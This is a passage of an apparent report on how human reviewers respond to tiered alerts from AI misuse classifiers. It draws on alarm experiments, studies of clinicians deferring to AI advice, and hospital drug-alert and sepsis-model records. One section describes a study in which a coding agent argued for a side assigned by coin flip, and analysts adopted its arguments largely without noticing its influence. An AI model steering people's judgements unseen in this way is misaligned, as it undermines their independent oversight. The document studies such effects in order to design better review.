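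Probability matching is a poor policy when the alarms all look alike. Suppose that 30 of 100 alarms are true, and that a needless response counts as 1 point of harm and a miss as 10. Answering every alarm does 70 points of harm, and ignoring every alarm does 300. Someone who matches the 30% rate by answering 30 alarms at random will, on average, make 21 needless responses and miss 21 real events, which adds up to 231 points. People can do better when they can look at the evidence behind each alarm, and the cry-wolf effect shrinks when participants can check the raw data. Misuse reviewers can read the conversation, so they are probably less likely to dismiss a flag outright than a volunteer who sees only a red light. But checking takes time, and a reviewer who expects a false flag may read quickly.

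Alarm researchers distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on with other work when it is silent). In two experiments, people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems. False alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks, presumably because people who didn't trust the alarm to sound kept checking the systems themselves. The two effects seemed largely separate, but in other experiments false alarms also made people less willing to rely on the alarm's silence.

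Unlike these participants, misuse reviewers seldom find out what the classifier has missed. False flags can therefore make them trust its alerts less, but they rarely get to check whether they are right to trust it when it flags nothing.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 35 data points from 20 studies and estimated that people do better without an aid once its reliability falls below about 70%. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, which suggests that they rely on a poor aid to free attention for other work. Reliability also counts the cases where the aid correctly raises no alert, so this limit does not translate into a minimum precision for a tier. In the running example, the classifier is right about 99.0% of the time at the loose cut point and 99.98% of the time at the strict one. Both are far above 70%, although more than 99% of the flags at the loose cut point are false.

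### Graded alarms

The closest laboratory equivalent of an alert tier is the likelihood alarm, which indicates how probable a problem is instead of only sounding or staying silent. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988. Their participants did a tracking task while judging whether four displayed numbers came from a signal or from noise, and a simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the load.

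Wiczorek and colleagues compared three alarm systems with different numbers of levels, counting silence as a level. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 master's students did subtraction to order chemicals and had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container the alarm flagged. Thirty percent of the containers were faulty. All three systems flagged 68 of 100 containers and differed only in how they graded the flags. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback, then learned the true precision of each level.

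| Alarm system | Colour of alert | Precision | Alerts | Average responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Four levels | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults did not fall significantly. Grading the alerts shifted students' responses towards those most likely to be true, without making them respond more often overall. The same shift occurred in an earlier experiment with the same set-up, where people answered 99% of red alerts and 31% of yellow ones.

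Students with the four-level system ignored 33 of the 34 yellow alerts, about six of which were true. This was the right choice under the experiment's scoring. Students lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless repair, so a repair was worthwhile only if the chance of a fault was above 50%. By the same rule, students with the two-level system should have ignored every alarm, yet they answered more than half. Because the penalties were equal, the experiment is weak evidence that reviewers will neglect a low tier when a miss is much worse than a needless review. In the cost example, a missed harm costs a thousand times as much as a review, so ignoring the low tier as these students did would be a serious mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether higher stakes would keep people attentive to a tier where one conversation in 450 is harmful.

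The students also treated the four levels almost as two, ignoring yellow and usually acting on amber and red. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that a two-level alarm with a higher cut point would work as well. Researchers at the laboratory then tested this with about 60 students, and the stricter alarm, with a precision of 69%, did better than any of the graded systems. Students who used it missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm missed more faults than the other systems did. They almost always followed it, so nearly all the faults they missed were ones the alarm had missed too. With the four-level system, 10 of 14 students ignored most yellow alerts.

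This result supports a strict cut point for alerts that require an immediate response, such as paging a specialist. It is less relevant to the review that follows an alert. The students had no evidence about a container other than the alarm, so obeying a good alarm was the best they could do. An operator pays reviewers to notice when the classifier is wrong, which they can't do if they always agree with it.

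Other comparisons don't show how many levels are best. Shurtleff (1991) tested systems with four, six and eight levels for telling friends from foes. The four-level and eight-level systems beat a two-level alarm, but the graded systems did not differ significantly from one another. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), found no benefit from grading warnings about aircraft on a collision course. The chemical-plant students reduced four levels to two, which is not surprising because they could only repair a container or leave it. Their behaviour fits the theoretical argument that a tier is useful only if it has its own action.

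### When the machine is wrong

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of research on automation bias and concluded that it affects both experts and novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest medical example, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but were actually part of the experiment. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

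| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The effect may differ in size in real products, because a 30% error rate after a perfect start is artificial. In misuse review, similar conditions are most likely in a top tier that is usually right. Reviewers of a tier with 3% precision quickly learn that a flag is weak evidence of misuse.

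Studies with larger samples found similar results. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a study led by Jabbour in which 457 clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When shown AI predictions with a systematic bias, the clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate than without help. In another experiment, on 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice also reduced accuracy below baseline. Correct advice produced a tenfold improvement, presumably measured in odds, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Withholding good advice altogether would therefore sacrifice a large gain in accuracy.

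People trained to evaluate AI advice can still be misled by it. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers, then had them work through six written cases. Physicians who could consult accurate AI advice on every case scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose available advice had errors planted in three cases scored 73.3%. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the average loss on them was about 23 points, twice the average loss across all six. Bihorac points out that the experiment can't show how much the course helped, because everyone took it.

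Some experiments find the opposite fault, that people rely too little on an aid. McCarley (2020) had people detect signals with an aid that gave a verdict and an estimate of its certainty. The aid would have been right about 93% of the time if signals had appeared in half the trials. People using it did little better than the least efficient models of teamwork that McCarley considered, and much worse than pairs of people working together, because they underused its advice.

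These findings are compatible if people can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose a reviewer sides with the classifier in 70% of disagreements, whether or not it is right. That reviewer will look stubborn when the classifier is nearly always right and gullible in an experiment that deliberately includes wrong advice. Telling reviewers to trust the classifier more or less would then reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Reviewers need evidence in the conversation itself to tell whether the classifier is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

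Evidence from ordinary medical practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who had not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and they showed no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment. But the comparison pools all patients, so it could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor copied a mistake. Doctors and the chatbot may also have agreed most of the time, leaving little influence to detect.

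### Showing a score, a label or a reason

An interface can give reviewers a number, a tier label, a written explanation or none of these. The graded-alarm experiments show that a label alone can greatly change behaviour. Students responded to 56% of flags when all flags were red, but to only 23% of those that the three-level system marked yellow. The students had only the label to go on, so the effect is probably smaller for reviewers who read a whole conversation.

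Showing reviewers a confidence score doesn't necessarily help them use the classifier better. McCarley's participants saw how certain the aid was on each trial but still combined its advice poorly with their own judgement. Chowdhury and Tanvir report that showing analysts misaligned confidence scores increases missed attacks, but this result follows from the assumptions in their simulation. They assume that analysts who see raw scores escalate only alerts scoring above 0.7, while those with the redesigned display follow its much lower cut point. They propose a study with real analysts to test these assumptions.

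Written or visual reasons for an alert give the reviewer something to check, but they may not prevent mistakes. In Jabbour's study, showing clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A guard model built on a language model can write fluent reasons for both false and true flags, so a reviewer learns little by checking only whether a reason sounds plausible.

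In the most detailed test of a language model's arguments, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), 50 practitioners of causal inference worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They analysed data on an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end the programme. The analysis involved four choices between two defensible methods, and a coin flip decided which method the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip.

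The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a weaker effect, moving it by 17 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. But in an exploratory analysis, the leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

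Both options were reasonable here, so following the agent wasn't an error. The nearest equivalent in misuse review is a borderline conversation that could be decided either way under the policy. A machine-written reason might settle many such cases, even though the reviewer's notes would appear to record an independent decision. It would probably also push different reviewers in the same direction. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A second reviewer who sees the same reason is therefore a weaker check than one who sees only the conversation.

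### Judging before seeing the score

The timing of an alert may matter as much as its content. KIberblick reports that in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment, the agent gave its view before the analyst took a position in 77% of decisions. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites more direct evidence from radiology, where software marks possible lesions on an image. Clinicians over-relied on the marks more when they were there from the start than when they appeared after the clinician's first decision.

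Later advice can still sway people who judge first. When the agent disagreed with the side analysts had already taken, 60% switched. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's lean had a 53-percentage-point effect on switching. A bare score may be less persuasive than an agent that argues its case, but the result is a reason to save the reviewer's first verdict before showing anything else. The operator can then measure how often reviewers change their verdicts after seeing the score, and whether the changes are improvements.

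Reviewers may need to know the category of harm and the deadline before they read a conversation, since these determine who reads it and how soon. They don't need to see the classifier's score, such as a probability of 0.97, before reading. Even with the score hidden, they know the classifier flagged everything in the queue, unless the operator mixes in unflagged conversations. Showing the score after the first verdict keeps some of the benefit of correct advice, but reviewers must then look again at each conversation where they disagree with the classifier.

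### Missing what is rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when no machine misleads them. In a search task run by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The prevalence of harm that a reviewer sees is the precision of the tier. In the running example it is 29% in the top band, 3.2% in the middle band and 0.22% in the lowest, so the catch rate may fall from the top band to the lowest. An operator that uses one catch rate for all three bands can make a bad decision. If it measured 70% on the lower bands and applied that figure everywhere, the cost formula would set the cut point for automatic blocking at 24.8%. Blocking the whole top band would then seem right, even though reviewers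 probably catch more than 70% of the harmful conversations in that band.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a target prevalence of 1% to 30% and one of 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, reviewers should demand more evidence when targets are rare, so the shift is harmful only if they demand more than the operator's costs justify. People may also stop looking sooner when targets are rare.

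The average is probably too large. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified. Results also vary across studies, and *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

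Feedback is an important part of the explanation. The shift was almost one standard deviation larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which may teach people to expect nothing. The effect reverses in some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback. As examples of a category become rarer, people widen it to include cases they would once have left out.

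Deciding whether a conversation breaks a policy involves both searching and sorting. A reviewer may overlook one dangerous request in a long technical exchange, or may begin to see harm in harmless exchanges after weeks with few real cases. It isn't clear which tendency would be stronger. Moderators also get lopsided feedback, because users who lose an account can appeal, while a missed harm often produces no complaint. This imbalance could matter a lot. In a study by Kunar and colleagues, cited by Caruso and colleagues, exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the usual bias among people screening mammograms, so that they reported too many targets.

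Simple ways to help people find rare targets have rarely worked. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including showing searchers which areas they had not looked at, filming them and making them wait before answering. Results on having two people search are mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task and only one improved detection. That change added short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues got a similar improvement by planting known targets throughout the task, as long as the planted targets resembled the real ones.

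### From students to reviewers on shift

Many of these participants were students, but using professionals would probably not change the direction of the results. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals in the low-prevalence effect, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and security officers are susceptible to it. Professionals can also be less aware of being influenced. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents with seven to nine years' experience relied on manipulated listing prices as heavily as students did, but largely denied it, whereas the students admitted it. However, experience clearly reduced the damage from wrong advice among Dratsch's radiologists, so results from students may exaggerate that damage.

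The stakes in alarm experiments are tiny. A wrong decision in the chemical-plant experiment cost a student about four euro cents, and both kinds of error cost the same. Rewards had some effect in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, where people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when all targets earned the same. But how often a target appeared affected performance more than its reward did. Telling reviewers that a rare category is serious may therefore help without fully making up for its rarity.

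Prevalence in the laboratory is also rarely as low as in a misuse queue. The students in the alarm experiment worked with a fault rate of 30%. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, which covers the running example's middle band but not its lowest. Their results suggest that lowering prevalence from 2% to 0.2% would add only about 0.1 standard deviations to the shift, though few experiments have tested rates below 1%.

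The greatest difference between the experiment and a reviewer's job is how long each lasts. To learn how far to trust an alarm, the students practiced on 100 containers with feedback and were told the alarm's true precision. They then used it for about 20 minutes. A reviewer who reads 100 conversations a day from the lowest band sees a harmful one about every four or five working days, and may never find out about the ones they miss. So the reviewer has far less information about the tier's precision and far more time to get used to false flags. A two-hour session cannot show whether attention keeps falling over months or levels off.

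## Hospital records and trials: drug alerts and bedside alarms

Many hospital systems log each alert and what the recipient did next, so researchers can see how professionals respond over months and years. Researchers have also run a few trials of alert tiers, including one that an ethics board stopped because the top tier was delaying treatment.

### How hospitals tier drug warnings

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software can check it against the patient's other drugs and warn of harmful interactions. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes a three-tier scheme that Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, introduced in 2001. The last column of the table shows the share of alerts in each tier, out of 16,603 from 31 primary care practices over a year.

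| Tier | Risk from the drug pair | What the doctor must do | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Life-threatening | Drop one of the drugs (a hard stop) | 0.4% |
| Level 2 | Lower | Drop one, or give a reason for keeping both | 22.7% |
| Level 3 | Lower still | Nothing; a note appears on the screen | 76.9% |

A typical Level 1 pair is sildenafil (Viagra) and a nitrate for heart disease. Under the previous system, every warning interrupted the doctor, who had to type a reason to override it. If the mix of alerts stayed the same, tiering removed about three-quarters of the interruptions.

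Each tier has its own action, as the theory of tiers recommends, but the scheme sorts drug pairs mainly by severity. The doctor has certainly ordered both drugs, but they may not harm this particular patient, and the tier is at best a rough guide to whether they will. A misuse team would do something similar if it sent every conversation about weapons to its top tier, whatever the classifier's score.

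Experts also disagree about severity. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* ran the same 130 prescriptions through several commercial databases. One database flagged 766 interactions and rated 45% of them major, while another flagged 1,172 and rated 5.5% major. The cut points for severity come with the database a hospital buys, and many hospitals change them. In *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015), an expert panel at one medical centre reviewed the 201 most frequent alerts and lowered the severity of 99.

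### A hospital with tiers and a hospital without

The best-known evidence for tiering comes from Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*. They compared 71,350 alerts at two academic hospitals over one year. Both hospitals used the same service to check for interactions, but only one displayed the alerts in tiers. An alert counted as accepted if the doctor changed the order to avoid the interaction.

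| Severity | Accepted at the tiered hospital | Accepted at the untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

Doctors at the tiered hospital accepted 100% of the most severe alerts because the software did not let them go ahead with those drug combinations. The moderate alerts are better evidence of how tiers affect people, because doctors could override them. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide on the same comparison, suggests that acceptance was higher at the tiered hospital because doctors were interrupted less often and so had less alert fatigue.

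That explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two hospitals cannot confirm it. The hospitals had different doctors and patients, and Paterno and colleagues did not measure acceptance at the tiered hospital before it had tiers. Acceptance also varied between settings that both used tiers. In the outpatient practices Paterno studied, which used the three-tier scheme during the same year, doctors accepted 46% of Level 2 alerts, compared with 29% of moderate alerts for inpatients at the tiered hospital. This gap of 17 percentage points is almost as large as the 19-point gap between the two hospitals.

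Doctors at the untiered hospital accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones, so they could partly tell the two kinds apart without tiers. They still overrode about two-thirds of the warnings about the most dangerous drug combinations.

### What an override rate measures

High override rates are normal in hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

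These override rates are a problem only if the alerts deserved a response, and often they didn't. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Of 1,000 alerts, about 91 would need action. A doctor who acted on exactly those 91 would override 90.9% of the alerts, and so would a doctor who accepted 91 at random, but the second doctor would act on only about 8 of the 91 that needed action.

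Researchers therefore ask experts to judge whether each override was appropriate, but the answers vary widely. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interactions and from 63.4% to 100% for drug allergies. Experts within a study usually agreed, so much of the variation must come from differences in the alerts, the patients and the criteria. In two studies led by the same researcher, Nanji, experts judged 12% and 62% of interaction overrides appropriate. Likewise, two misuse teams with slightly different policies could get very different results, even if the reviewers within each team all agree.

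**Severe alerts in Leuven.** Doctors at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium must type a reason and confirm a password to override a "very severe" drug interaction alert. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues counted 38,409 of these alerts in two years. Doctors initially accepted only 11.8%. But when pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The pharmacists read the doctors' reasons before judging, which may have made them lenient, but this is unlikely to explain most of the other 96.8%.

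A design flaw caused many of the alerts. The software flagged interacting drugs prescribed within seven days of each other, even if the patient never took them at the same time. Switching a patient from one blood thinner to another therefore triggered a very severe alert, and pairs of blood thinners accounted for half of the total. Correcting that rule would probably have helped more than training doctors.

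The Leuven figures also show that an override rate is a poor guide to individual alerts. Doctors overrode 92.4% of alerts about one group of blood thinners combined with another blood thinner. They overrode the same share of alerts about drugs that a particular liver enzyme breaks down, combined with drugs that speed up the enzyme. Yet the pharmacists recommended a change in 1.1% of the overrides they reviewed for the blood thinners and 17.8% for the enzyme interactions.

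**Password-protected overrides.** At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors who wanted to prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs had to phone a pharmacist for a random password that changed every day. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) reports that doctors still overrode 111 of 170 distinct alerts, or 65.3%. The password made careless overrides much harder, so inattentive clicking can't explain these. Nasuhara and colleagues found no resulting incidents in the patients' records up to 28 months later, but with only 111 cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 2.7%.

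The hospital's log originally contained 1,449 alerts, most of them repeats. Some doctors cancelled an order when the alert appeared, thought about it, and then placed the same order again with a password. A simple count would treat this as an acceptance followed by an override, though the doctor made only one decision. The extra effort made doctors stop and think, but nearly all of them chose "others" when the system asked for a reason, so their answers gave almost no information about why they disagreed with the alert.

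Some overrides do lead to harm. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (Chou, Boyce and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Edrees and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 87.3% of high-priority alerts, and experts considered fewer than half of those overrides appropriate. Harm from drugs followed 9.4% of the inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of the appropriate ones. Sicker patients may explain some of that difference, but it suggests that the experts' judgements reflected real differences in risk.

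A doctor may also override an alert and still act on it. In Poly and colleagues' review, one of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts was that they would monitor the patient. If the warning prompted the monitoring, it worked, but it is still logged as overridden. A misuse reviewer may likewise close an alert but decide to watch the account, so the review tool should record that decision separately from a plain dismissal.

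### Workload, repetition and fatigue

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue: overload, in which clinicians get too much information to pick out what matters, and desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received 326,000 drug alerts and about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and screening tests.

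With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. At that rate, two additional reminders per visit would cut acceptance by about half. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, but patient count is a weak measure of time pressure because a clinician with few patients a year may work part-time and be just as rushed.

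These results support the overload explanation, but ignoring reminders could also be partly why some clinicians receive more of them. A reminder about an overdue vaccine probably keeps appearing until someone acts on it, so clinicians who ignore reminders will receive more reminders and more repeats. Dismissing a repeat may also be sensible if the clinician has already considered the matter. We can learn less from the drug alerts because the typical clinician accepted almost none of them, which left acceptance little room to fall.

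Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation in the six new reminders they followed over time, but they cite a study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of allergy alerts overridden at two medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Changes in the alerts or in patients' allergy records could explain such a slow rise. Attention can decline over months, but it doesn't always, and repetition looks like a better target for improvement than the age of an alert.

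### Removing alerts

If too many alerts cause fatigue, removing the less important ones should make people respond better to the rest. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center tried this in 2014 by raising its cut point for drug interaction alerts from "intermediate" to "severe". *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares five months before the change with five months after. Among orders that triggered only one alert, the number of interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that doctors accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

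Doctors may not have changed their behaviour. They accepted 398 interaction alerts before the change and 175 after it. If they had always accepted about 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced the same increase in the acceptance rate. The hospital could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in its earlier data. Its doctors also did not become more attentive to other warnings, accepting the same share of duplicate-drug alerts as before and a slightly smaller share of allergy alerts.

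An operator that raises a cut point will run into the same problem. Reviewers will almost certainly uphold a larger share of flags because the remaining flags are better, and the operator could wrongly conclude that their attention has recovered. It should compare how reviewers treat flags above the new cut point before and after the change. Doctors at Bayview also accepted 223 fewer alerts after the hospital removed some, so they had found some use in the removed ones, although nobody knows how many of those would have prevented harm.

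Hospitals have had better results from making alerts more specific. Chou and colleagues cite a project by Daniels and colleagues that added patient details to 30.2% of interaction alerts and suppressed another 16.5%. The override rate fell from 93.9% to 46.8%. Muylle and colleagues limited warnings about drugs that raise potassium to patients whose recent potassium was already fairly high. This removed 92.8% of the interruptions without significantly affecting how often patients developed dangerously high potassium. Chou and colleagues tested their own rules for eight common interactions on past hospital records and found that the rules could have more than halved interruptions. A misuse detection system could similarly use the rest of the conversation or the account's history to resolve doubtful flags before a person sees them.

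Most studies of this kind are weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, checked the quality of 13 randomised trials and 56 before-and-after studies. Only two of the trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal changes. If a hospital changes its alerts in January and measures the effect in June, any difference may be due to patients having different illnesses in summer.

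### The cost of a hard stop

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes one of the few randomised trials of a forceful top alert tier, which Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people taking warfarin. At two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, 985 clinicians got an alert that blocked any order combining the two drugs. Another 986 continued with the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

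The block changed prescribing: clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the other group would have received an alert. But four patients in the alert group had treatment delayed or omitted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, a critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment, and two others got their warfarin one and three days late. None of the four was harmed, according to Penn Medicine, but the university's ethics board ended the trial early. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether denying it to the comparison group was ethical.

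The alerts in the blocked group concerned 52 patients, so about one in 13 had treatment delayed or omitted. Under the three-action rule, the trial gave an idea of B, the harm done by a wrongful block, but not of how much harm the blocks prevented. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that they can't say whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had checked how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. The board could see the four delayed treatments but not any bleeding that the alert prevented. Operators that block conversations automatically can likewise see the harm from wrongful blocks more easily than the harm that blocking prevents.

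The trial also shows that a block can do harm even when people can appeal it. Clinicians could phone the pharmacy at any time, but patients still waited up to three days. An operator that lets users appeal a block should therefore set a response time for appeals, as it does for alerts. Even this forceful alert worked best in the first three months and then steadily lost some of its effect, perhaps because clinicians learned ways around it.

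### Bedside alarms

Intensive care monitors sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or the software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm for 461 adults, and trained nurses checked 12,671 rhythm alarms against the stored signals. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, by one of Drew's colleagues, puts the total at more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 beds in a month, or over 1,000 per bed per day. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day are typical and that 86% to 99.5% of them are false. The higher count probably includes silent on-screen messages.

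Precision differed greatly among the six types of rhythm alarm that the nurses checked. It was 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes, and 3.3% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow one. Fibrillation alarms are a natural top tier because they are usually right and the right response is well known. For four of the six types, including bradycardia, the right response is less clear even when the alarm is true. Giving those four types the same urgent sound would start the cry-wolf effect by mixing the fibrillation alarms with many false ones.

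Many hospitals have quietened monitors by downgrading alarms from "crisis" to "advisory" or to a silent message, according to *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*. Others have widened the limits, which makes the monitor less sensitive, without checking whether patients remained safe. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes a unit that lowered its blood oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay before the alarm sounds from 10 to 15 seconds. The delay removes alarms for brief dips that correct themselves. A misuse team could similarly wait for a second suspicious message before alerting anyone, at least for harms where one message does little damage.

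A moderate reduction in alarms may be too small for staff to notice. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot project in which an intensive care unit changed its default alarm limits and trained its nurses in alarm management. The targeted alarms fell by 24%, even though the unit had tightened one limit and alarms for extra heartbeats rose from 3,233 to 5,330. The nurses' attitudes to alarms and their alarm fatigue did not improve. If a nurse hears 200 alarms a day for one patient and the hospital removes a quarter of them, 150 remain, and most of those are probably still false.

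### A sepsis score with a local cut point

Drug warnings and most bedside alarms follow fixed rules, but the Epic Sepsis Model works much more like a safety classifier. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and each hospital picks the score that triggers an alert. Epic, an American medical-records company, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises an early outside test in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases with a precision of 12%. It gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it only 63% of the time.

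Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a version that hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It performed better than the first version at all four. The table shows the score at which each system would have caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

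| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score needed | Precision per patient | Precision per score, next four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 2% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 2% |

A shared cut point of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% everywhere else, partly because each health system had tuned the model on its own patients, so a score of 25 did not mean the same thing in each place. MetroHealth had the least sepsis but better precision than Michigan because the model gave fewer false alarms there, so a lower base rate does not always mean lower precision. An operator that copies another company's cut point, or uses one cut point for two of its own products, should expect similar differences in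 catch rate and precision.

The last two columns differ because the model updates its score every 15 minutes. The per-patient count treats an alert as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay, while the per-score count requires sepsis within four hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap at three hospitals near Boston that used the untuned version. With a cut point of 25, precision was 14.5% per patient (6 false alerts for each true one) but about 4% per prediction (24 false alerts for each true one). A misuse team could similarly make its classifier look better by reporting precision per account when its reviewers receive alerts about single messages.

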